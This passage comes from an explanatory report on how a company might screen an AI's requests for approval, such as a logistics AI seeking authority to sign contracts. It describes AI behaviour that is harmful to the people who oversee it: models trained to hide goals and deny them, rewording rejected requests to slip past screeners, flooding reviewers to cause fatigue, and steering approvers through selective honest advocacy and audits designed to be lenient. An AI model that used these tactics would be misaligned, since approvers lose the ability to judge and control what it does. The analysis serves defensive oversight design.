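Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested their probes on falsehoods that no researcher had planted. Models developed in China often repeat the Chinese government's position on politically sensitive questions. The probes separated these models' false answers from their truthful ones with an AUROC of at least 98% on every model but the smallest.

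The probe has a serious limitation, because it can catch a false denial in one context and miss the same denial in another. The eighth model organism was trained to steer business customers towards a fictional cloud provider and to deny doing so. At a false alarm rate of 2%, the probe caught 94% of its false denials to business customers, but only 2% of the same denials to users of the free service. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest the model may not "believe" it has the goal when it talks to free users. An AI could therefore pass an interview in a test session and still lie in the approval request, so the probe should run on the request itself.

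A probe for lies also doesn't help with statements that are true but misleading, which Hollinsworth and colleagues say they are not trying to detect. It may miss some false statements too, if the model's reasoning has led it to treat them as true. In *Trilemma*, 20 agents recognised in their reasoning that a claim was false before making it. Eighteen of them then found reasons to dismiss the doubt, and 12 of those ended up treating the claim as true.

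For the logistics company, a probe would be most useful for checking the AI's claim that it wants authority only to keep shipments on time, since no record can settle that. A high score would be a good reason to investigate, but a low score shouldn't persuade anyone to sign. A probe that detects political falsehoods well may not detect an AI hiding its motives from approvers, and the cloud-provider model shows that a probe's result can depend on whom the AI thinks it is talking to.

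### The risk that nobody mentions

Suppose all five claims in the request are true. The records support every claim they can be used to check, and both approvers get the same text. A fresh copy of the AI gives the same deadline and figures, and a probe finds nothing that the AI believes to be false. The request passes every check, but the approvers still don't know that the lawyers found serious mistakes in three contracts.

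Better versions of these checks wouldn't help, because they all start from the text of the request. An honest advocate may leave some of the opposing case to others, but the approvers need to know about a risk this large. The company has to start from the decision the approvers are making instead. It could require every request for standing authority to state how many errors the pre-signature checks found in the past year. The AI would then have to report the three contracts, leave a visible blank, or give a false number that the lawyers' files would expose. Someone must still specify what the model should have said, which is the difficulty in Shi and colleagues' work, but this is manageable for one type of decision at one company.

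A list like this covers only the risks someone anticipated. To find others, the screener could give a fresh copy of the AI access to the lawyers' files as well as the freight data, and ask it for the strongest reason to refuse the request. The copy might also withhold the reason, but it would have to do so when asked directly.

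## Error rates when manipulation is rare, requests repeat and approvers are several

Every check described so far lets some manipulative requests through and flags some honest ones. The harm these errors do depends partly on factors outside the screener, beginning with how often the AI manipulates.

### Precision and base rates

When the finance director sees a flag, he needs to know how likely it is to be right. That is the screener's precision, the share of flagged messages that really are manipulative. It depends on the miss rate, the false alarm rate and the prevalence, or base rate, which is the share of all requests that are manipulative:

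precision = prevalence × (1 − miss rate) ÷ [prevalence × (1 − miss rate) + (1 − prevalence) × false alarm rate]

Suppose the logistics AI sends 10,000 requests a year and 10 are manipulative. A screener that catches 85% of manipulative requests will flag 8 or 9 of them. If it also flags 5% of the 9,990 honest requests, it will raise about 500 false flags, so fewer than 2% of all flags will be correct. The approvers would see about two false flags every working day and a correct one about every six weeks.

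Catching more manipulation would barely raise precision. A screener that caught all manipulation but still flagged 5% of honest requests would have a precision of 2%. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.4%, the figure Anthropic reports for its full command classifier, would leave about 40 false flags a year and raise precision to about 18%. For half the flags to be right, the screener could flag no more than about one honest request in 1,200.

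The table gives the precision of a screener that catches 85% of manipulative requests.

| Manipulative requests | 5% false alarms | 0.4% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2% | 18% |
| 1 in 100 | 15% | 68% |
| 1 in 10 | 65% | 96% |

People tend to overestimate how likely a positive result is to be right when the condition is rare. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) gives the standard example of breast cancer screening, in which a mammogram detects 80% of cancers and clears 90% of healthy women. Because only 1% of the women screened have cancer, about 7% of those who test positive have it. An approver told that the screener catches 85% of manipulative messages may likewise assume that a flag is 85% likely to be right.

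Published scores can give the same false impression, since most come from tests in which manipulation is common. Jiang and colleagues' best detector was right in about two flags out of three when one reply in eleven was exploitative. Its published figures imply a false alarm rate of about 3.6%. If one reply in a thousand were exploitative, only about 2% of its flags would be right. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for AI monitors, addresses this by calculating precision, the share of flags that are right, for a base rate that the user chooses.

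A detector's precision also depends on the kind of honest requests it screens. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) tested a detector with an AUROC of 88%, at a threshold meant to catch 80% of attacks. With attacks in 2% of cases and a mixture of easy and hard harmless cases, it raised 12 false alerts for every true one, a precision of 7.6%. Precision would have been 11.7% with only the easy harmless cases and 3.9% with only the hard ones. For the logistics company, the hard cases are honest requests with real deadlines or dangers, and a freight business probably has many of them.

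Nobody knows how common manipulation is in approval requests, and a single rate for all AIs may not be meaningful. A well-trained model might never manipulate its approvers, while another might do so in one request in ten. The total number of flags can help distinguish such models even when individual flags are nearly worthless as evidence. If all of an AI's 10,000 requests in a year are honest, the 5% screener should raise about 500 flags, give or take 45. If 100 of the requests were manipulative, there would be about 80 more flags, which is too many to attribute to chance. Ten manipulative requests would add only about eight, which is well within the chance variation.

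### What false flags do to the people who read them

Hospitals have long had this problem, because their software warns clinicians about drug interactions and reminds them of overdue tests. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (2017), Ancker, Edwards and colleagues studied 112 clinicians in and around New York City who received more than 1.2 million reminders and 326,000 drug alerts. The typical clinician accepted 19% of the reminders and almost none of the drug alerts.

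Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder they received per visit, and 10% less likely for each five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that were repeats. Acceptance of newly introduced reminders did not decline over the following months, so the problem seems to have been too many uninformative alerts at once rather than boredom with a familiar one. The study is observational, and it used repeats as a stand-in for useless alerts because a million alerts were too many to review by hand. Still, it suggests that the screener should flag a problem once per request instead of on every reply.

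Clinicians are right to ignore useless alerts, and many overrides in hospitals are justified. But overriding can become a habit that leads clinicians to overlook the alerts that matter, according to *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*. AI companies expect the same problem with approvals. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* notes that Anthropic and Perplexity both named approval fatigue as a core vulnerability in their responses to a US government consultation.

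People are more likely to miss targets that are rare, even when they are paying attention. In a simulated baggage search described in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, people were four times as likely to miss a target when targets appeared in 1% of trials as when they appeared in 50%. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that this effect also occurs in trained radiologists and airport screeners, and that it is hard to reduce. About one in 60 of the logistics company's 508 flags would be a real case, which is close to the 1% condition. If the person investigating all the flags wrongly dismissed 40% of the real cases, the company would catch 51% of manipulative requests instead of 85%.

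### Repeated tries

If the AI can reword a flagged request and send it again, the miss rate for a single message understates the risk. If each attempt independently has a 15% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts passes is 1 − 0.85ⁿ, or about 80% for ten attempts.

But some resubmission is useful because screeners also flag honest requests. The table shows both effects for a screener with a 15% miss rate and a 5% false alarm rate.

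| Attempts allowed | Some version of a manipulative request passes | An honest request fails every time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 5% |
| 2 | 28% | 0.25% |
| 3 | 39% | 0.01% |
| 10 | 80% | Practically never |

A second attempt gets through nearly all the honest requests that were blocked the first time, but it almost doubles the chance that a manipulative one gets through. Further attempts help honest senders little. If the attempts were independent, it would therefore make sense to limit them to two and then have a person look at every version.

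Repeated attempts won't be entirely independent. Many classifiers give an identical message the same score every time, so sending it again changes nothing. The screener will also miss some kinds of manipulation more often than others. Jiang and colleagues' detector, for example, missed exploitative pressure on customers short of money nearly twice as often as on customers with nobody to talk to. In the extreme case, where 15% of manipulative requests always pass and the rest never do, ten attempts are no better than one. A sender that varies its approach will do better than that, and one that learns from each refusal could exceed the 80% success rate of ten independent attempts. An honest request with a real deadline is still urgent after rewording, so the screener may well flag it again.

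Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has a limit of this kind. It can try another approach after the classifier blocks an action, but it falls back on manual approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. Under the assumptions in the table, a manipulative request would have a 39% chance of passing before it was blocked three times in a row.

A limit also needs a definition of what counts as the same request. One person interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners handle permissions, refused several requests, but the agent carried on by another route. The interviewee couldn't tell whether it still respected the boundary. After a refusal, the logistics AI might likewise ask for authority over $2 million contracts, write to the other approver, or wait a month. When counting attempts, the company should group them by the authority the AI is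 seeking, whatever the wording, and attach earlier flags to each new request so that the approvers can see, for example, that it is the fourth version.

Keeping every flag makes a false flag more likely in long exchanges. If the AI answers ten questions honestly and the screener wrongly flags 5% of honest answers, there is a 40% chance of at least one false flag. Repeated false alarms could also explain some apparent evidence of success. Anthropic says that about 10% of Claude Code sessions at one customer, Gusto, include a denial, and takes this as evidence that the classifier is "doing real work". At a false alarm rate of 0.4%, 26 harmless actions per session would be enough to produce a denial in 10% of sessions.

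The AI could also tire its approvers with unrelated requests. *Oversight Has a Capacity* simulates a reviewer who is perfectly reliable for the first 25 reviews and then gets steadily worse. When the system sent this reviewer 88% of routine actions, a malicious action hidden among 50 harmless ones was approved 40% of the time. When the system sent only 26%, the attack failed until there were about 100 harmless actions. These results come from an assumed fatigue curve, not from observing people, but they are a reason to limit how many requests the AI can send as well as how often it can retry one.

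### Two approvers, one blind spot

Requiring two signatures should make manipulation much harder if the screener's misses are independent. Suppose the AI writes a separate manipulative message to each approver, and both must pass a screener with a 15% miss rate. With independent misses, the chance that both pass is 0.15 × 0.15, or 2.25%. But if the same screener reads both messages and they use the same trick, it may either catch both or miss both. The chance that both pass then stays near 15%, so the second signature adds almost no protection.

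Most real cases will be somewhere in between. If the correlation between the misses is *r*, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (always occurring together), the chance that both messages pass is 2.25% + *r* × 12.75%. A correlation of 0.5 gives 8.6%, nearly four times the figure for independent misses.

The approvers' own mistakes are correlated too. Under Condorcet's jury theorem, a majority of jurors becomes almost certain to be right as the jury grows, provided that each juror is more often right than wrong and they judge independently. In *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* (2004), Dietrich and List argue that this independence usually fails because jurors all rely on the same body of evidence rather than observing the truth directly. If that evidence is misleading, adding jurors doesn't correct the error. The two approvers are in this position if everything they know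 about the request comes from the AI.

A second check can easily lose its independence, as nurses' double checks of medication show. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a systematic review, cites observations in which nurses carried out more than 90% of the required double checks, but only about 1% of the checks were fully independent. In most of the others, the first nurse's information or behaviour influenced the second, and these checks did not significantly reduce errors. The review recommends that the second nurse work from the original order, without cues from the first. The finance director should therefore decide before he learns what the head of operations decided, and should look at something other than the AI's message, such as the carriers' terms or the lawyers' files.

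### What a second screener adds

The company could instead give each approver a different screener, or run several on every request. This helps only if they make different mistakes, and AI judges often make the same ones. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had judges choose the better of two responses and measured how often they erred together. They converted the correlation into an effective number of independent judges:

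effective number = *n* ÷ [1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*]

The main panel had ten judges, made from five small open-weight models with two prompts each. The average correlation between their errors was 0.21, so the ten were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Three stronger judges from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were right 91% to 93% of the time, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they made the same mistake together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. If two screeners each missed 15% of manipulative messages and their errors were as closely correlated, about 9% of manipulative messages would get past both.

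Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found an even smaller benefit from using nine judges from seven model families. The judges classified how one sentence relates to another. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, but if their errors had been independent, this would be expected less than once. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with the 99.99% expected from independent judges. Some of these errors may not be real, because the "right" answer was the majority view of 100 people, and many of the items were ones people disagree about. But the panel was also worth only two independent judges when the task was to pick the better response.

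Using different companies' models is evidently not enough to prevent shared errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared hundreds of models and found that errors were more alike when models shared a developer or architecture, or were similar in size. More accurate models shared more errors even after allowing for these factors. On one leaderboard, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% expected by chance. Kim and colleagues suggest that newer models may be converging despite surface differences. Shared training data is a plausible cause, though neither they nor Hossain and colleagues isolated one.

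Kim and colleagues also found that judges overrated less accurate models, especially ones from their own developer, because a judge marks a wrong answer correct if it would have given the same one. So the company should screen the logistics AI's messages with a model from a different family if it has a choice.

Mixing strong and weak models makes the judges somewhat more independent. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, the correlation between a frontier judge and a small open-weight one was 0.07. Adding five small judges to six frontier ones doubled the effective number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8. But a majority vote of this mixed panel was 91.5% accurate, compared with 93.3% for the three strong judges alone, because the weaker judges' votes counted equally. On a second dataset, about safety, the mixed panel did better than the three strong judges.

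Screeners that look at different evidence should share fewer errors than two judges who read the same paragraph. If one reads the wording and another compares the claims with company records, the second could catch a calmly worded lie that the first misses. No one seems to have measured how strongly such screeners' errors are correlated for approval requests, but the company can estimate this by running both screeners on 200 manipulative test messages and counting how many both miss. If each misses 30 and their errors are independent, four or five of the missed messages should be the same. If 25 are the same, the second screener adds very little.

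The company needs known answers for this test because screeners can agree and still be wrong. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) describes how to find a minimum level of shared error without labels by looking for contradictions in the models' answers. But this method misses mistakes that the models share and make consistently.

Error rates also depend on how the company combines the screeners' verdicts. With two independent screeners that each miss 15% and falsely flag 5%, flagging a request if either objects cuts misses to 2.25% but raises false alarms to 9.75%. If one request in a thousand is manipulative, precision falls to 1%. Flagging only if both object raises precision to 22% but lets 28% of manipulative requests through. Using a trained model to combine detectors doesn't necessarily prevent extra false alarms. In *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026),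 a study of detectors for AI-generated images, the combined system had more than nine times the false alarm rate of one detector used alone. If 1% of images were AI-generated, the combined system's precision would be 13%, against 57% for the single detector.

### Choosing the threshold

The right threshold depends on what each kind of error costs. For 10,000 requests, the expected cost is

(manipulative requests × miss rate × cost of a miss) + (honest requests × false alarm rate × cost of a false alarm)

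The cost of a miss should be an average that allows for approvers refusing some manipulative requests anyway.

Anthropic's command classifier provides two realistic settings, although they come from tests on actions, not messages. The sensitive setting uses only the first stage and has a 6.6% miss rate and an 8.5% false alarm rate. The strict setting uses both stages and has a 17% miss rate and a 0.4% false alarm rate. This example again assumes that 10 of 10,000 requests are manipulative, and that each false alarm costs $50 in staff time and delay.

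| Cost of a missed manipulative request | Sensitive setting | Strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | $45,800 | $10,500 |
| $500,000 | $372,000 | $852,000 |

The strict setting costs much less for small contracts, where false alarms make up most of the sensitive setting's cost, but the sensitive setting costs less for large ones. The two settings cost the same when a miss costs about 780 times as much as a false alarm, or $39,000 here. If manipulation were ten times as common, that ratio would be about 77. These figures are rough because the miss rates come from only 52 dangerous actions. With the usual margin of error, a measured rate of 17% could mean a true rate of about 9% to 30%.

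The right threshold depends on how common bad requests are, as well as on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. *Oversight Has a Capacity* counts a missed catastrophe as 50 times worse than a false alarm. On its test set, where about two thirds of the actions needed a person's attention, the best policy by that weighting was to send almost everything to a person. If only one request in a thousand were bad, the same weighting would favour the strict setting.

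The calculation also treats every false alarm as equally harmful, which is doubtful given the evidence on alert fatigue. The 500th false flag of the year wastes as much time as the first, but it may also make approvers less likely to heed the next true one. In the same simulation, with a reviewer who could handle 25 reviews reliably, 57% of dangerous actions got through when the system sent everything for review, and 42% when it sent 64%. If fatigue works roughly like this, the company should set a somewhat higher threshold for routine requests than the calculation gives.

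The request for standing authority is different because it is rare and much depends on it. Suppose wrongly granting it would cost $5 million, the value of a single contract at the limit. If the base rate of manipulation were 1 in 1,000, a request that passed the sensitive setting would still have about a 1 in 14,000 chance of being manipulative. A check that was sure to catch the manipulation would then be worth up to about $360, and more if requests for power are manipulative more often than requests to book a truck. The company should have someone check such a request whether or not the screener flags it.

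## Honest arguments that sway approvers and give a screener nothing to flag

Suppose the logistics company had a screener that flagged every manipulative request and nothing else. The approvers would still have to decide about the standing authority, and they would still rely mostly on what the AI had written. If the AI can persuade them honestly, with true statements and relevant reasons, the screener will correctly pass the request.

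The argument has four steps.

1. A screener flags manipulative content and nothing else.
2. Honest advocacy contains no manipulative content.
3. Honest advocacy is sometimes enough to settle an approver's decision.
4. The sender chooses what to advocate.

It follows that a screener with no errors can leave the decision in the sender's hands.

The first two steps are close to true by definition. A screener that also flagged one-sidedness would flag nearly everything, because nearly every request for approval is one-sided. The fourth step holds whenever an AI writes its own requests. The third is a claim about people, and the experiments with hidden goals don't quite establish it. Akbulut and colleagues' model changed minds while using few manipulative cues, but it did use some, and nobody can say how much of the effect came from the rest of what it wrote. A trial published in October 2026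 comes closer to establishing the third step.

### Fifty analysts and a coin flip

People who hand work to an AI agent usually assume that they still make the important decisions. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes a test of that assumption, and *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, by Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, reports it in full. The researchers gave 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates what causes what, about an hour's work with the coding agent Claude Code. The board of a fictional farming cooperative wanted to know whether to extend its subsidised advisory service to every member or discontinue it. The service had to raise productivity by about 3% to 4% to be worth keeping, but the board had not said what it meant by productivity.

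To reach an estimate, the analysts therefore had to make four choices. Each choice had two defensible options and could move the estimate by several percentage points. For every analyst and every choice, a coin flip decided which option the agent would favour. The agent had hidden instructions to raise its option when the choice came up and make the best honest case for it. It was not allowed to lie, invent data or hide bad results, and it could change its mind if the data clearly went against its option. The analysts did not know that the agent had an assigned preference.

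The analysts matched the coin 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the agent had no influence. The options in the table come from Turner's *AI advice and expert judgment* (2026), and the rates come from a Chinese news report, 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026).

| Choice | Options | Went with the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Yield per hectare, or yield per unit of operating cost | 92% |
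| Weighting | Every farm counts equally, or bigger producers count more | 90% |
| Method | Compare changes over time, or compare levels and adjust for differences | 82% |
| Farms covered | Enrolled farms only, or the whole membership | 81% |

Some analysts would have chosen the agent's option anyway, so the paper's main estimate is how much the coin changed their choices. Analysts were 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option if the agent favoured it than if the agent favoured the other one. Whichever option the agent favoured, 86% of analysts chose it and 14% chose the other, which gives the 72-point difference. The 95% confidence interval is 60 to 83 points, and even the low end is a very large effect.

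KIberblick's German report *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) found that in 77% of decisions the agent stated its view before the analyst had taken a position, so it often had no opinion to overcome. In 39% of them the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. But having an opinion didn't protect analysts much. In the 38 cases where an analyst had already stated a preference, they switched 60% of the time when the agent then argued for the other side, and 6% of the time when it agreed with them. One analyst had spent more than 40 minutes reading the background and writing out a plan. The agent built the model and argued for changes at two of the four points, and the analyst replied that they would use its recommendation.

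We can't tell from the trial whether people like this were persuaded or just went along, because every analyst got a preference together with arguments for it. The difference hardly matters to the company, since the AI's preference decides the outcome either way.

The analysts could read every argument the agent made, so the result does not seem to be subliminal manipulation, although 新智元 reports that Alex Imas of Google DeepMind called it a classic case. The agent's assigned preference was hidden, so it counts as manipulative under Smith and colleagues' definition, covert steering towards a hidden objective. But the researchers hid that preference. When the logistics AI asks for authority to sign contracts, the answer it favours is obvious, and its arguments could be just as good as the agent's.

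### What the analysts said afterwards

Most of the analysts remembered their decisions accurately. When asked to justify them, 77% repeated an argument the agent had made, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any of their answers. Just over half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Analysts who had followed the agent every time were about as confident in their recommendation (71 out of 100) as those who had departed from it at least once (73).

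This is a problem for the written justifications that IMDA suggests for high-risk approvals. If approvers behave like these analysts, the finance director will write a fluent paragraph about nine-day delays and lost carriers, and whoever reviews the log will mistake it for the director's own reasoning.

People's impressions of the AI don't help much either, even when it is trying to mislead them. In Sabour and colleagues' experiment, since published in a journal, advisers secretly promoted worse options. In the purchase scenarios, 86.8% of participants called the adviser with only a hidden goal helpful, and 78.9% said the same of the one that also had a list of tactics, according to Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026). This suggests that "I found it helpful" is weak evidence about both honest and dishonest advocacy, although these advisers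 were not honest.

### The weaker result, and the limits

The agent had less direct influence on the final recommendation. A fifth coin flip determined whether it leaned towards or against extending the service. When it leaned towards extending, 54% of analysts recommended an extension, compared with 36% when it leaned against. The paper puts the effect at 17 points with a p-value of 0.069, which misses the usual standard for significance. By a rough calculation, the data are compatible with anything from no effect to one of about 35 points. The researchers' explanation is that analysts had little left to decide once they had an estimate, because it was either above or below the board's threshold.

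That would mean the influence had come earlier. In an analysis that Herdagdelen and colleagues call exploratory, the four coin flips on method alone predicted 82% of the recommendations to extend or discontinue, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common answer. So someone who controls how something is measured may not need to argue about what to do with the result.

The researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started, which left room to choose an analysis that suited the early data. It's hard to see how any such choice could produce a 72-point effect. The 82% figure deserves more caution because it was not among the registered estimates.

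The analysts were skilled in the method but new to farming, and nearly a third had at most two years' experience of analysis work. The study also used a single task with made-up data. Lasser (2026), in *Will we soon vote on system prompts for governments?*, points out that the task was fairly low-stakes and value-neutral, and suspects that people are easier to sway on things that matter less to them. If so, two executives deciding whether to give up their own review of $5 million contracts should be harder to sway. But the executives may have only a page of text to go on, whereas the analysts had the data in front of them for an hour.

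The evidence is mixed on whether expertise protects people from an agent's influence. Neither research experience nor education, self-rated skill or trust in AI reliably reduced that influence, according to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026). In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Qianou Ma and colleagues (2026) watched 20 professionals do a data-science hiring test with an agent and found that experts more often left the task unfinished so they could check the agent's output. These results are compatible, because people taking the hiring test could produce invalid work that an expert could catch, whereas careful checking finds no error when both options are defensible.

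Neither option in the trial was wrong, which is the most important limit for the argument. The trial shows that honest advocacy can settle a choice between two reasonable options, but not that it can lead experts to a bad one. That ought to be harder, since bad options have fewer honest arguments in their favour.

### Persuasion by weight of facts

Research on politics also suggests that facts account for much of AI's persuasive effect. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues had 19 language models discuss 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 people. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and the choice of prompt made it up to 27% more persuasive. Tailoring messages to the individual mattered less. The best prompt was simply an instruction to provide many facts and evidence, and it worked better than prompts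 based on psychological techniques such as moral reframing. More generally, the models persuaded more when their messages contained more checkable claims.

A screener looking for guilt trips would find little in such messages, but not all of them were honest. Hackenburg and colleagues checked more than 466,000 claims and found that the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. A screener that compared claims with records would therefore have had something to flag, and the study can't show how persuasive equally fact-dense messages would be if every claim were true. Lin and colleagues studied elections in the US, Canada and Poland in *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (2025) and similarly found that the models relied mainly on facts and evidence, not all of it accurate.

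A request dense with claims is also harder to check. Approvers will not look up 25 claims, and at the error rate of Yang and colleagues' detector, the chance of a false flag on an honest request rises from about 11% with five claims to more than 40% with 25.

It may not be possible to separate a model's arguments from its manner. Dönmez and Falenska (2025), in *I understand your perspective*, compared counter-arguments by three language models with comments that had changed someone's mind on a Reddit debating forum. Nearly all the models' messages included an expression of trust, often the phrase in the title. In the successful human comments, trust was the second rarest of the nine social signals the study measured. In 83% of comparisons, crowdworkers guessed that the model's argument was more likely to change the poster's view, but these guesses don't measure actual persuasion. The models,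 which included GPT-3.5, were also old and small. Still, if newer models write similarly, a screener that treats a courteous opening as a manipulative cue will flag almost every message.

### How much a sender can gain without lying

Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow's *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011) models how far someone can sway a perfectly rational decision-maker by controlling what she learns. In its example of a prosecutor and a judge, three defendants in ten are guilty, and the judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor chooses what investigation to carry out and must report the result truthfully. By choosing well, he gets convictions in 60% of cases, even though the judge knows exactly what he is doing.

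Suppose the head of operations thinks a request like the AI's is 60% likely to be safe, and she won't sign unless she is at least 90% sure. The AI proposes an audit of its past contracts and commits to reporting the result, whatever it is. It designs the audit so that a safe arrangement always passes and an unsafe one passes one time in six. To do this, it might sample mostly routine contracts, where drafting faults seldom show.

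In a hypothetical set of 90 such requests, 54 are safe and 36 are not. The audit passes all 54 safe ones and 6 of the unsafe ones. Since 54 of the 60 that pass are safe, a pass makes her exactly 90% sure that a request is safe, and she signs. She approves two thirds of the requests, when she would have approved none without the audit.

To get the general formula, call her starting belief, or prior, *p*, her threshold *t*, and the chance that an unsafe request passes *q*. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a request is safe once it has passed is

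*p* ÷ [*p* + (1 − *p*) × *q*]

The sender wants *q* as high as possible without this falling below *t*. Setting the two equal gives

*q* = *p*(1 − *t*) ÷ [(1 − *p*)*t*]

With *p* at 0.6 and *t* at 0.9, that is 0.06 ÷ 0.36, or one in six. The share of all requests that she approves is *p* + (1 − *p*)*q*, which simplifies to

share approved = *p* ÷ *t*

the prior divided by the threshold, here 0.6 ÷ 0.9.

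No other audit would get her to sign a larger share of requests. She signs only when she is at least 90% sure a request is safe, so at least 90% of what she signs must be safe and at most 10% can be mistakes. Since only 60% of requests are safe, she can sign at most 60% ÷ 90%, or about 67%, of all requests. The cap on mistakes is one minus her threshold, so she can lower it by requiring more certainty.

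| Certainty she requires | Requests approved | Approvals that are unsafe | Unsafe requests approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 86% | 30% | 64% |
| 90% | 67% | 10% | 17% |
| 99% | 61% | 1% | 1.5% |

Even with bad approvals capped at 10%, the audit leaves the approver no better off than if she had refused all 90 requests. She needs to be 90% sure before she signs, which means she treats a bad approval as doing nine times as much harm as a good one does good. Her 6 bad approvals therefore cancel out her 54 good ones. An audit that caught every unsafe arrangement would have left her with the full benefit of those 54. The AI has instead arranged things so that all the benefit of the information goes to itself. The screener has nothing to flag, because the sentence "this arrangement passed the audit" is true every time.

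If both approvers start with the same belief and see only this audit, the AI has to satisfy only the stricter of them, so the second signature adds less than it seems to. A finance director who needed to be 95% sure would bring approvals down to 63%, and the head of operations would agree to everything the director approved.

### Where the cap fails

The 10% cap depends on strong assumptions. The approver has to know how the audit works, hold a correct prior and update it by Bayes' rule. The AI has to choose the audit before it knows the result, and report the result whatever it is.

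If her prior is wrong, the cap no longer holds. Suppose she believes 60% of such requests are safe, but only 30% are. Out of 90 requests, the same audit then passes all 27 safe ones and about 10 unsafe ones, so 28% of her approvals are mistakes. Even if her prior is right, she may not know how lenient the audit is and may take any pass as proof. The AI can then choose an audit that everything passes, and she will approve all 90 requests, 40% of which are unsafe. The analysts in Anthropic's trial were in a similar position, since they didn't know that the agent would have argued for the opposite option if the coin had landed the other way.

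Commitment matters because without it the AI can choose which results to show. If an unsafe arrangement goes through five independent audits, each with a one-in-six chance of passing it, the AI has about a 60% chance of getting at least one pass to show. A rational approver would therefore assume that any missing results are bad. Paul Milgrom's 1981 paper *Good News and Bad News* showed that if buyers are this suspicious and can verify a seller's claims, the seller will reveal everything. But this requires buyers to know what kind of information the seller has. The head of operations has never heard of the lawyers' findings, so she has no reason to be suspicious when the AI doesn't mention them.

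A model's habits stay fixed between one round of training and the next, so a habit of proposing lenient audits would work like a commitment to a reporting rule, even if the model had never planned it. Approvers might not know about the habit, though.

### Whether approvers need protection from good arguments

One obvious objection is that none of this is a problem, because approvers ought to be moved by good arguments. An approver whom no argument could move would be useless, and if an honest case for the authority convinces the finance director, maybe the company should grant it. Ignoring the AI also has risks. Eleven analysts chose to do the farming task without the agent, and six of them made errors serious enough to invalidate their results, compared with three of the 50 who used it. This gives little reason to think that people do better alone, though the evidence is weak because the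 group without the agent was small and self-selected.

The objection is right about single arguments, but an approver responds to a selection of them. Nine-day delays and two lost carriers are good reasons to grant the authority, but they would weigh less if the approvers also knew about the three faulty contracts. A rule against hiding facts would deal with that case but not with every case, since the agent in the trial was under such a rule and still influenced the analysts. Herdagdelen and colleagues, as quoted by KIberblick, attribute its influence to "making the case for only one option". The agent seldom explained why a competent analyst might choose differently, and the analysts seldom asked it to.

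The objection also assumes that a convincing argument is evidence for its conclusion. That assumption fails when a question has no single right answer. The agent could make a convincing case for either option, so the persuasiveness of its case gave the analysts almost no evidence about which option suited the board. Turner worries that an analysis can look sound when its author has barely considered the choices it depends on.

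The logistics request contains choices like this. Suppose the AI has drafted 120 contracts worth $100 million in total, and three of them, worth $4 million each, had serious mistakes. Its error rate is 2.5% by number of contracts and 12% by value. Both figures are true, and both measures are reasonable. If the finance director would accept any rate under 5%, whoever picks the measure has made the decision, and there is nothing wrong with a request that gives the 2.5% and a sensible reason for counting contracts.

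When both measures are defensible, a single choice between them does no harm, but a consistent preference across many choices can. A real AI's preferences aren't assigned at random. When the researchers ran the agent without assigning it a side, it picked the same five options in 91% of runs. An AI that steadily preferred more authority could favour the higher limit, the longer term and the more flattering measure of its own record whenever these choices came up, with a respectable argument for each. The approvers would end up granting a great deal without ever having read a bad argument. To notice, they would have to see the case for the other options, which a screener doesn't supply.

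## Warning the approver, rewriting the message or withholding it

When the screener flags a request, the logistics company can block it, send it to another reviewer, warn the approvers, have a model rewrite it in neutral words, or show the approvers the case against it. If only one request in a thousand is manipulative, most flags will be false, so the company should judge each response largely by how it affects honest requests.

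| Response | If the flag is right | If the flag is false |
|---|---|---|
| Block the request | The pressure never reaches the approvers | An honest request is late or fails |
| Send it to another reviewer | Someone with more time can investigate | The company pays for the time and the delay |
| Warn the approvers | They may discount the message | They may discount good reasons, and trust the AI less |
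| Rewrite it neutrally | The pressure goes but the facts stay | A real danger may sound minor, and facts may change |
| Add the case against | Approvers learn what the AI left out | They have more to read, including weak objections |

### Blocking and second review

Blocking suits Anthropic's coding agent. When the classifier stops a command, the agent gets the reason and an instruction to find a safer way to do the task without working around the block. A false alarm usually leads to one retry, because the agent can usually do the task another way.

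Approval requests often have no such alternative. If the logistics AI needs a truck tonight and the screener wrongly blocks the request, the company may lose the truck. Wrongly blocking the request for standing authority does less damage, because people can keep signing contracts themselves while someone investigates.

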